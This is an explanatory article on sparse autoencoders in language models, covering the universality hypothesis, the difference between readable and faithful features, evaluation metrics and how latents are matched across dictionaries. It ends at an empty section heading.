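# Universality of learned features across language models, corpora and human readers

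## Sparse autoencoders and the idea that models learn the same features

Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn to detect the same properties of their input. For language models, researchers often test it on the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate parts. A person or another language model can look at the texts on which a unit is active and describe it in a phrase such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms". One question is whether the same units appear in other models, in models trained on other texts, and in other languages. A separate question, which may have a different answer, is whether readers can make sense of the units wherever they appear.

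A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It processes the tokens through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations have 512 entries each. We can picture each activation as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

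### Why single neurons are hard to read

An activation is hard to interpret one number at a time because a single number can have several unrelated meanings. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, and some neurons in image classifiers do have a plain meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that fire for curves of one particular orientation. But the same network has a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and not because of some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The problem seems to be worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic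 neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more than *n* features, with some interference between them. When one feature is active, others whose directions partly overlap with its own look slightly active too. This does little harm as long as features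 are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two that interfere will seldom be active together.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

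There are at least two complications. First, neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show. In their example, a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires for one of the tokens, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two tokens. Second, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent experiments showing that some features with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but the standard SAE still looks for directions.

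### From activation to sparse code and back

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, it is natural to look for a large set of directions, a few of which add up to any given activation. An SAE learns such a set. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast it with the classic use of an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a smaller middle layer and then reconstructs the input. The middle layer of an SAE can be larger than the input, but only a few of its entries may be nonzero for any one input. These entries are called latents, and the full set of them is the dictionary. The SAE is trained on the activations that the language model produces while processing a corpus (a body of text), and this training does not change the language model.

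Let *x* be an activation. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder of the basic version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder first subtracts a fixed offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent, and multiplying it by the activation gives a score for how far the activation points that latent's way. A second offset, $b_{\text{enc}}$, shifts the scores, and the function ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. What remains is the sparse code *z*, one strength per latent and most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

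$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active latents by their strengths, adds them up and puts the offset back. Training adjusts both matrices to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus the sum of all the strengths times a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. With no penalty at all, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. Note that nothing in this loss concerns meaning. That many latents turn out to be readable is a finding about trained SAEs, and no part of the training guarantees it.

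The penalty has a side effect, in that it pulls all strengths towards zero, including those of latents that ought to be strongly active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK version, which keeps the *k* highest scores for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

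In an invented example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. The activation (3, 1) scores 3 on A, 1 on B and −2.6 on C. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, so the code is (3, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 when λ = 0.1. A TopK version with *k* = 1 would keep only A and return (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

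Now suppose that features A and C occur together, with strengths 2 and 1. Their sum, (1.4, −0.8), scores 1.4 on A, −0.8 on B and −0.2 on C. The code is (1.4, 0, 0), so A is 1.4 instead of 2 and C is 0 instead of 1. This is interference, and it is why the method relies on sparsity. Such collisions are unavoidable in two dimensions, but researchers hope they are uncommon in a space of many dimensions with features that rarely occur together.

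Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The number of working latents can be smaller than the nominal size, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but they reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE.

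### How much of the model the reconstruction keeps

Two measures of quality recur in this literature. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A value of 0.8 means that the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation in the activations. But the measure weights all variation equally, whether or not the model's predictions depend on it.

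Cross-entropy recovered addresses the predictions. Cross-entropy is a model's average loss on the next token, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the token that in fact came next. Researchers run the model three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and with a baseline that wipes the activation out, usually by setting it to zero. Then

$$\text{cross-entropy recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

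Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the dictionary they examined most closely, and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents.

These percentages depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose inserting an SAE raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.1. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 7.0, the SAE recovers 98%, but against a baseline with a loss of 2.5, the same SAE recovers 80%. Gao and colleagues criticize their own result for this reason. Their largest SAE recovers 98.2% by the zeroing measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

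Even an accurate, high reconstruction score would not establish that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each, and it would have no interesting structure.

### How a latent gets its label

Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but not a description of what it represents. When there are millions of latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues devised in 2023 for single neurons. The researchers run the model over a corpus and record where the latent is active. They show passages with high activity to a language model, which writes a short label. They then give the label and some new passages to a language model that has not seen the latent's actual activity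 on them, and it predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Cunningham and colleagues list the labels of the first five latents in one dictionary. The latents are in arbitrary order, so nobody picked these five for their quality. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" seems just as clear but scored 0.19, and a label about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which is worse than making no prediction.

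Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced predicting activation strengths with yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, a model is given a latent's label and identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. The tests should include passages that don't activate the latent, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text and a good label should help the model predict that too.

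A latent's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be concise but too narrow, because they miss the latent's weaker activity. Examples spread evenly over all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to be informative, and a lenient test fails to catch this. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" got a high score. The corpus also matters. When Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-latent dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, 15% of the latents never fired, so there were no examples to label them from. On text closer to the SAE's own training data, the share was 1%.

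It seems right to treat a label as a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They ask for tests on unseen text that include near misses, passages that resemble the labelled property without having it. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues has been examined closely. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The label is therefore a fairly reliable guide to when the latent fires. It is a less reliable guide to when the latent does not fire, because the latent does not fire on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. These findings concern language models, not human readers.

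### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks, which Olah and colleagues labelled speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a network, and the second was that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Others had suggested something similar and had shown that different networks develop highly correlated neurons. Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough to establish universality, because detectors for two different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, would also correlate well.

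Their evidence was modest, and they called it anecdotal. They found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four vision networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet images. They suspected that the hypothesis was probably true, but allowed that a few low-level visual features might be the exception.

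The kind of science that is possible depends on how universal features are. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and consult it for every new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to choose a handful of important models, study each from scratch, and hope that the models stopped changing every year. For language models with millions of latents, a label that carried over to the next model would save the work of writing and testing it again. Simple baselines have beaten SAEs at detecting or steering concepts that the researcher names in advance, but Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs remain powerful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify. Reusable labels may matter most for this kind of discovery, because it requires going through the dictionary, which labels make feasible.

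According to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, superposition makes structure like that of the vision networks much harder to find in language models. SAEs gave researchers units they could compare despite superposition, but also put a second trained network between the researcher and the model. Olah and colleagues could compare neurons already present in each network, whereas a latent exists only once someone has trained an SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model may not contain the same latents, so a mismatch between two models may come from the SAEs. A match is also ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues note that activations reflect the text as well as the model, so a latent may appear in both models because of patterns in the corpus.

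## Two meanings of a universal feature basis: readable by everyone, or true of every model

A set of features could be universal because everyone can read it, or because it is true of every model. *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls these universal interpretability and universal faithfulness. The post offers the distinction as a helpful way of thinking and sets no thresholds. Nobody can check every model, corpus and reader, so a test of either claim must specify which ones it covers and what score counts as a pass.

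### One label for every reader

Let *S*(ℓ, *r*, *c*) be the score that reader *r*, a person or a language model, gets when using the label ℓ to predict a latent's activity on new passages from corpus *c*, and let τ be the pass mark. For a stated set of readers *R* and a stated set of corpora *C*, the latent is universally interpretable if

$$\exists\, \ell \;\; \forall r \in R \;\; \forall c \in C: \quad S(\ell, r, c) \ge \tau$$

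For a latent to qualify, every reader must pass on every corpus using the same label. A dictionary is universally interpretable if a stated share of its latents, say 80%, qualify. Averaging scores over corpora could hide a failure, since 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 even though the latent fails on the third corpus.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. A weaker claim lets the label vary with the reader and the corpus:

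$$\forall r \in R \;\; \forall c \in C \;\; \exists\, \ell: \quad S(\ell, r, c) \ge \tau$$

Suppose the pass mark is 0.7, the corpus is computer code, and one reader knows only English and another only Urdu. An English label scores 0.8 with the English reader and 0 with the Urdu reader, and an Urdu label does the reverse. Each reader has a label that passes, but neither label passes for both. Printing both labels side by side easily fixes this. Differences in what readers know are harder to fix, since a two-word legal term may be enough for a lawyer and useless to everyone else.

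For corpora, the weaker claim rules out very little. A latent could satisfy it by standing for one thing in court judgments and another in chat logs, and neither label would help on a third corpus. A sensible middle position gives each group of readers its own label but requires that label to work on all the corpora. Labels also need a maximum length. Otherwise, someone could join the court and chat labels into one long label, and any latent that satisfied the weaker claim would also satisfy the stronger one.

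Even readers who share a language may understand a label differently. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain "related to", which is just as vague. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, but concede that such labels would need trained readers. So making labels more precise could make *R* smaller.

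The choice of test passages matters as well. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Suppose the test draws five random passages from a corpus in which a fraction *p* of passages mention 2001. The chance that the test catches the mistake is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

which is half a percent if one passage in a thousand mentions 2001. They therefore wrote test sentences to fit each label, and also searched a large corpus for sentences on which the neuron fired. They tried this on 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 under the original procedure. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the sentences on which the neuron fired. These were neurons and not SAE latents, but the sampling problem is the same for both.

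One good label is enough to show that a latent is readable, but even many bad labels do not show that it is unreadable, because a better one may exist. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent, which responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scoring a latent through a one-sentence label mixes up the quality of the label with the interpretability of the latent.

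### Reconstructing a model and predicting its behaviour

Faithfulness is about the model, so no reader appears in its definition. In the weak sense, a dictionary *D* is universally faithful for a stated set of models *M* if it reconstructs the activations of each of them well:

$$\exists\, D \;\; \forall m \in M \;\; \forall c \in C: \quad \text{explained variance}(D, m, c) \ge \tau$$

Cross-entropy recovered could replace explained variance. The order matters here too, because finding a good dictionary for each model is much easier than finding one dictionary for all of them. A plain list of directions cannot serve as a shared dictionary, since activations in different models have different numbers of entries and those entries mean different things. A shared dictionary needs a way to map to and from each model's activations, such as a separate encoder and decoder for each model with common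 latents.

Good reconstruction is only a proxy for what researchers want. *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, another LessWrong post, describes the real goal as a decomposition that captures "the true causal variables in the model". An accurate reconstruction could still divide the activation in a way unrelated to how later layers use it.

The strong sense therefore involves changing one latent and seeing what happens to the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The researcher encodes an activation, changes the strength of one latent, decodes the result and lets the model continue from there. Setting the strength to zero is called ablation, and adding a positive or negative amount is called steering. The comparison is with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction, so that the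 SAE's own error does not count as an effect of the latent. If *z* is the original code, *z*′ the edited code, $\hat{x}$ the decoder's reconstruction and $f_m$ the output of model *m*, the effect is

$$\Delta_m = f_m\big(\hat{x}(z')\big) - f_m\big(\hat{x}(z)\big)$$

A dictionary is strongly faithful if it is weakly faithful and, for a stated share of its latents, one description correctly predicts a nonzero effect in every stated model and on every stated corpus. The definition must include weak faithfulness because Δ compares two reconstructions and doesn't measure what both leave out. Without this requirement, a dictionary with a single well-understood latent could pass the causal test while missing 95% of the variation.

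Researchers have scored such predictions in different ways. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, generate text while amplifying one latent, then do the same for two random others. A language model is given the first latent's description and picks the matching set of text from the three, with a one in three chance of guessing right. Huang and colleagues instead replace a neuron's value with the value it has on a different input. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found that swapping values in sets of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels worked about as often as swapping values in random neurons, except on tasks about numbers. Neurons whose activity correlated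 with the relevant tokens did much better, which suggests that some of the information was there but the labels were a poor guide to its location.

### Four invented latents

A toy model shows that features can be readable without being faithful, and vice versa. Its activations consist of four numbers, each 0 or 1, and the SAE has one latent for each number. Later layers multiply the first number by 2 and add the result to the next-token score of the French word "le". They multiply the third by 3 and add the result to the score of a comma. They don't use the other two.

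| Latent | Active on | Effect of ablation | Readable | Strongly faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | French text | score of "le" falls by 2 | yes | yes |
| Q | questions | none | yes | no |
| H | 1,000 unrelated words | score of comma falls by 3 | no | yes |
| N | another 1,000 unrelated words | none | no | no |

The full dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, so weak faithfulness doesn't distinguish between these latents. A dictionary even scores higher on it for including the useless ones. If the four numbers vary equally, a dictionary that replaces Q and N with their averages explains only half of the variance, yet the model's predictions are unchanged.

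H is unreadable, but a description can still predict its effects. That description is the list of 1,000 words together with the number 3. A computer program could use it, but it is too long to be a label, and nobody could guess the next word on the list from the others. If a description had to be easy for people to understand, no latent could be both faithful and unreadable, and the two properties would not be independent.

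Q is unfaithful only in the strong sense, since the model does represent whether the text is a question. A readable latent could be less faithful than Q. *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* points out that adding layers to the encoder makes interpretability easier to achieve but reduces faithfulness. A deep enough encoder might compute whether a sentence is sarcastic even if the model doesn't, and its "sarcasm" latent would then describe the encoder rather than the model. The basic SAE's single encoding layer limits this risk but doesn't remove it. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a 2026 song about interpretability methods, warns that powerful methods can find structure even in random networks, and that SAEs can too.

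Real latents do not fit neatly into the four boxes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if applied directly to the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the list's top token. A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while a latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the "hair" latent was moderately amplified, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

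The "primary" latent resembles Q and the "hair" latent resembles H, but neither comparison is exact. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified "primary", the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary", which is what a latent that detects that word should make it do. The latent's output score is low because the score is based on the word "primary" itself. The "hair" latent is not active on words for hair, but it may well be active where such a word is likely to come next, and a reader could learn to predict that. Researchers should therefore write down which effect a description implies before they run a causal test.

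Arad and colleagues found high input scores mostly in the first half of the network and high output scores mostly in the last third. A few latents scored well on both. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both, like N. The researchers suggest these have intermediate roles, which seems plausible because a latent can affect a later layer without directly promoting any particular word.

A latent can also have more than one correct description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show one that activates on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war when amplified. A label based on only one of these behaviors would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They then compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 latents in Gemma 2. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of latents and had no clear relation for 13%. For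 the rest, one was more abstract than the other or the two complemented each other. We may therefore learn little about what a latent does from an input label, even one that passes the readability test.

### Readable on one corpus, misleading on another

Suppose a latent is active on words in capital letters. In a collection of contracts, nearly all such words are section headings, so the label "section headings" scores very well. That label fails on forum posts, where people use capitals to shout. The latent is still universally interpretable, because the label "words in capitals" works on both corpora.

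The problem is worse if no such label exists. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from online novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw only one corpus would have been confident about what the neuron meant. Across four corpora, the neurons they annotated had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. In the notation above, each corpus had a label, but apparently no single label fit all of them.

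Their explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. To check this, annotators also looked at the top ten sentences for random directions. They agreed that 82% of these sets had a pattern, compared with 80% of the sets for real neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Seeing a pattern in the top examples is very weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model.

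SAE latents might do better, because training selects directions that are rarely active, whereas a random direction has no such selection behind it. The evidence so far is mixed:

- *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that an SAE trained only on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet also worked on image activations, though the paper calls this observation very preliminary.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that detect whether a question is answerable. Latents that did best on one dataset could fail on others, even when the dictionary contained better ones.
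- Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that labels missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which uses image data, notes that the reconstruction objective gives no guarantee about how latents behave outside the training distribution. This is a good reason to name the corpora in any claim about readability.

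A corpus can also make a latent look meaningless. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead because no text in its corpus activated them. They wrote new prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers.

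### Recurrence, uniqueness and usefulness

Neither definition includes recurrence, the reappearance of a matching latent in a second dictionary. Latent H could recur in ten models and still be unreadable, and Q could recur in ten models that don't use it. This is easy to miss because the field uses "faithful" in different senses. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains SAEs on text generated by the language model, aiming to capture only what the model can do. But one of its main metrics measures recurrence, as the share of features that reappear when training starts from a different random seed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines faithfulness as how well an explanation fits a model. This is closer to the strong sense here, but it applies to explanations in general, not only to dictionaries.

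Faithfulness does not make a dictionary unique either. *Methodological disaster zone* observes that even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity, the data do not determine the features. For example, one latent with strength 2 could be replaced by two latents with the same direction and strength 1 each. The reconstruction and the sparsity penalty would stay the same, because 1 + 1 = 2. Two dictionaries could therefore both be faithful to a model but contain different features. Universal faithfulness requires only that *some* dictionary fits every model, and other dictionaries may fit equally well.

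A feature basis can also be judged by how useful it is for a task. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared 90 SAEs across three language models and found only a fairly weak positive association between an SAE's interpretability and how well it worked for steering. Part of the reason may be how researchers choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour. Arad and colleagues improved steering by discarding latents with low output scores. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average score on the AxBench benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08, so even a dictionary that describes a model correctly could be less useful for steering than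 a well-written prompt.

### What the usual metrics measure

*faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* uses "interpretability" more broadly than the definition above, to mean that latents are interesting and useful to people as well as understandable. It uses "explainability" for latents that people can merely understand. A dictionary made up entirely of latents for single words would be perfectly explainable but, according to the post, probably useless. Predicting activations from a label is closer to explainability, which is a narrower aim but one that an experiment can measure.

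The post's example of universality is an SAE trained on a small corpus of Urdu technical jargon. Its features would make no sense to most people but might appear in many multilingual models. The example is less clear under the definitions above. A reader who doesn't know Urdu would fail to predict a feature's activations even with a perfect English label, because they would also need to understand the passages. Appearing in many models makes a feature recurrent, but not necessarily faithful. Such an SAE would also probably reconstruct English text badly, so it could be universally faithful only for a set of corpora limited to Urdu.

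The post then sorts eight common metrics into the two groups. The last column of the table compares each with the definitions above.

| Metric | What it measures | Group in the post | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the latents' strengths | interpretability | none (sparsity) |
| L0 | number of active latents | interpretability | none (sparsity) |
| Probe loss | how badly a small classifier detects a chosen concept from the code | interpretability | none (presence of one concept) |
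| Activation prediction loss | how badly a label predicts activity on new text | interpretability | interpretability |
| Human analysis | a person's rating of a latent's top examples | interpretability | interpretability, if the person also predicts new text |
| MSE reconstruction | squared error of the reconstruction | faithfulness | weak faithfulness |
| Downstream reconstruction | squared error in all later layers when the reconstruction replaces the activation | faithfulness | weak faithfulness |
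| Downstream loss | change in the output probabilities after the same replacement | faithfulness | weak faithfulness |

L1 and L0 involve no reader. The post acknowledges this and calls L1 "a proxy for a proxy" of interpretability. A sparse code is easier to inspect, but latent N in the toy model is also very sparse. Probe loss is hard to classify, and researchers have used it to assess both interpretability and faithfulness. Gao and colleagues treated it as a sign of interpretability, while Robert Huben used it to check whether an SAE had faithfully recovered the board state from a model that plays Othello. A low probe loss shows that the code contains the information, but that information may be spread over many latents, none of which has a clear meaning.

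None of the eight metrics measures strong faithfulness. Downstream reconstruction and downstream loss intervene on the model, but they replace the whole activation, so they cannot show what any one latent does. The post notes that an SAE could lead to nearly the right output through circuits the model does not normally use. Each metric also applies to one SAE on one model, with one evaluation dataset. To measure universality, researchers would have to repeat the metrics across models, corpora and groups of readers and report the worst result.

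Newer test suites have more metrics, but these also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used suite. He measured how much each score changes when the same SAE is retested with a new random seed, whether scores track the ground truth on synthetic SAEs whose correct features are known, and whether they distinguish earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics failed badly enough that he advises against using them, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Small differences between two SAEs' scores on such a benchmark may therefore reflect only run-to-run variation in the test.

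## Do two dictionaries of one model contain the same features?

A mismatch between two models' dictionaries may come from the SAEs, so we first need to measure how well two SAEs of the *same* model agree. Suppose 40% of the latents in one model's dictionary have a match in another model's. If two dictionaries of a single model also share only 40%, the mismatch between models is no evidence that the models differ. If they share 90%, most of the mismatch probably comes from the models or their training texts. Researchers usually get this baseline by training two SAEs on the same activations and changing only the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights.

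### Matching latents by direction

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 4,052 in another. Researchers usually look for the counterpart by comparing the latents' directions in the decoder. The standard measure for two directions *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The comparison makes sense only within one layer of one model. Across models, researchers instead have to compare the inputs on which latents fire.

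Two methods of pairing latents are common. Best match gives each latent in one dictionary its most similar latent in the other, even if several latents end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment uses each partner only once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. Best match never gives a lower average similarity than one-to-one assignment, which may have to pair a latent with something other than its most similar counterpart. For example, suppose latents P and Q in one dictionary have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to latent R in the other, and of 0.1 and 0.3 to latent S. Best match pairs both P and Q with R, and both pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one assignment pairs P with R and Q with S, so only P passes.

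One-to-one assignment takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, a research group, needed eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 latents. But the two methods usually agree, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) got nearly identical sets of matched latents from both. The definition of a match can matter more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three different numbers for the same pair of SAEs: the average best-match similarity, the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the share that also passes a stricter test on the encoder's directions.

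In hundreds of dimensions, matches at a threshold of 0.7 almost never happen by chance, even though the threshold accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it, no latent had a match at 0.7 (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*). A match at this threshold is therefore not a coincidence, but the two latents could still represent different things.

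### Two exact dictionaries for dogs and cats

Let *a*, *d* and *c* be perpendicular unit vectors, where *a* stands for "animal", *d* for what is particular to dogs and *c* for what is particular to cats. Suppose the model's activation is *a* + *d* for a dog and *a* + *c* for a cat. One dictionary, "parts", contains *a*, *d* and *c*. Another, "wholes", contains *a* + *d* and *a* + *c*. Both reconstruct every input exactly, but "parts" needs two latents per input and "wholes" needs one.

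Whether an SAE learns parts or wholes depends on how it enforces sparsity. SAEs normally keep decoder directions at length 1, so the dog latent in wholes has direction (*a* + *d*)/√2 and strength √2. If the penalty is on summed strengths, it comes to 2λ per input for parts and about 1.41λ for wholes, so training favours wholes. TopK with *k* = 1 also favours wholes, because parts needs two latents for each animal and could use only one. With *k* = 2, both dictionaries have a loss of zero, and which one the SAE learns may depend on its starting weights.

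The cosine similarity between *a* + *d* and either *a* or *d* is 1/√2, or about 0.707. With best match and a threshold of 0.7, every latent in parts therefore has a match in wholes, and the two dictionaries look identical. One-to-one assignment leaves one of the three latents in parts unmatched. With a threshold of 0.71, no latents match.

If the data also includes inputs that are just *a*, such as text about animals in general, Wholes cannot rebuild them, but {*a*, *a* + *d*, *a* + *c*} can rebuild everything with one latent per input. Its "animal" latent doesn't fire on dogs or cats. Researchers call this absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent.

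In a related effect called feature splitting, several specific latents in a large dictionary replace a general one in a small dictionary. If an SAE has room for only one latent and the inputs are just dogs and cats, the best direction is 2*a* + *d* + *c*. That latent fires on both animals and captures three quarters of their squared length. With room for a second latent, the SAE can split it into a dog latent and a cat latent.

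### How much changes with the seed

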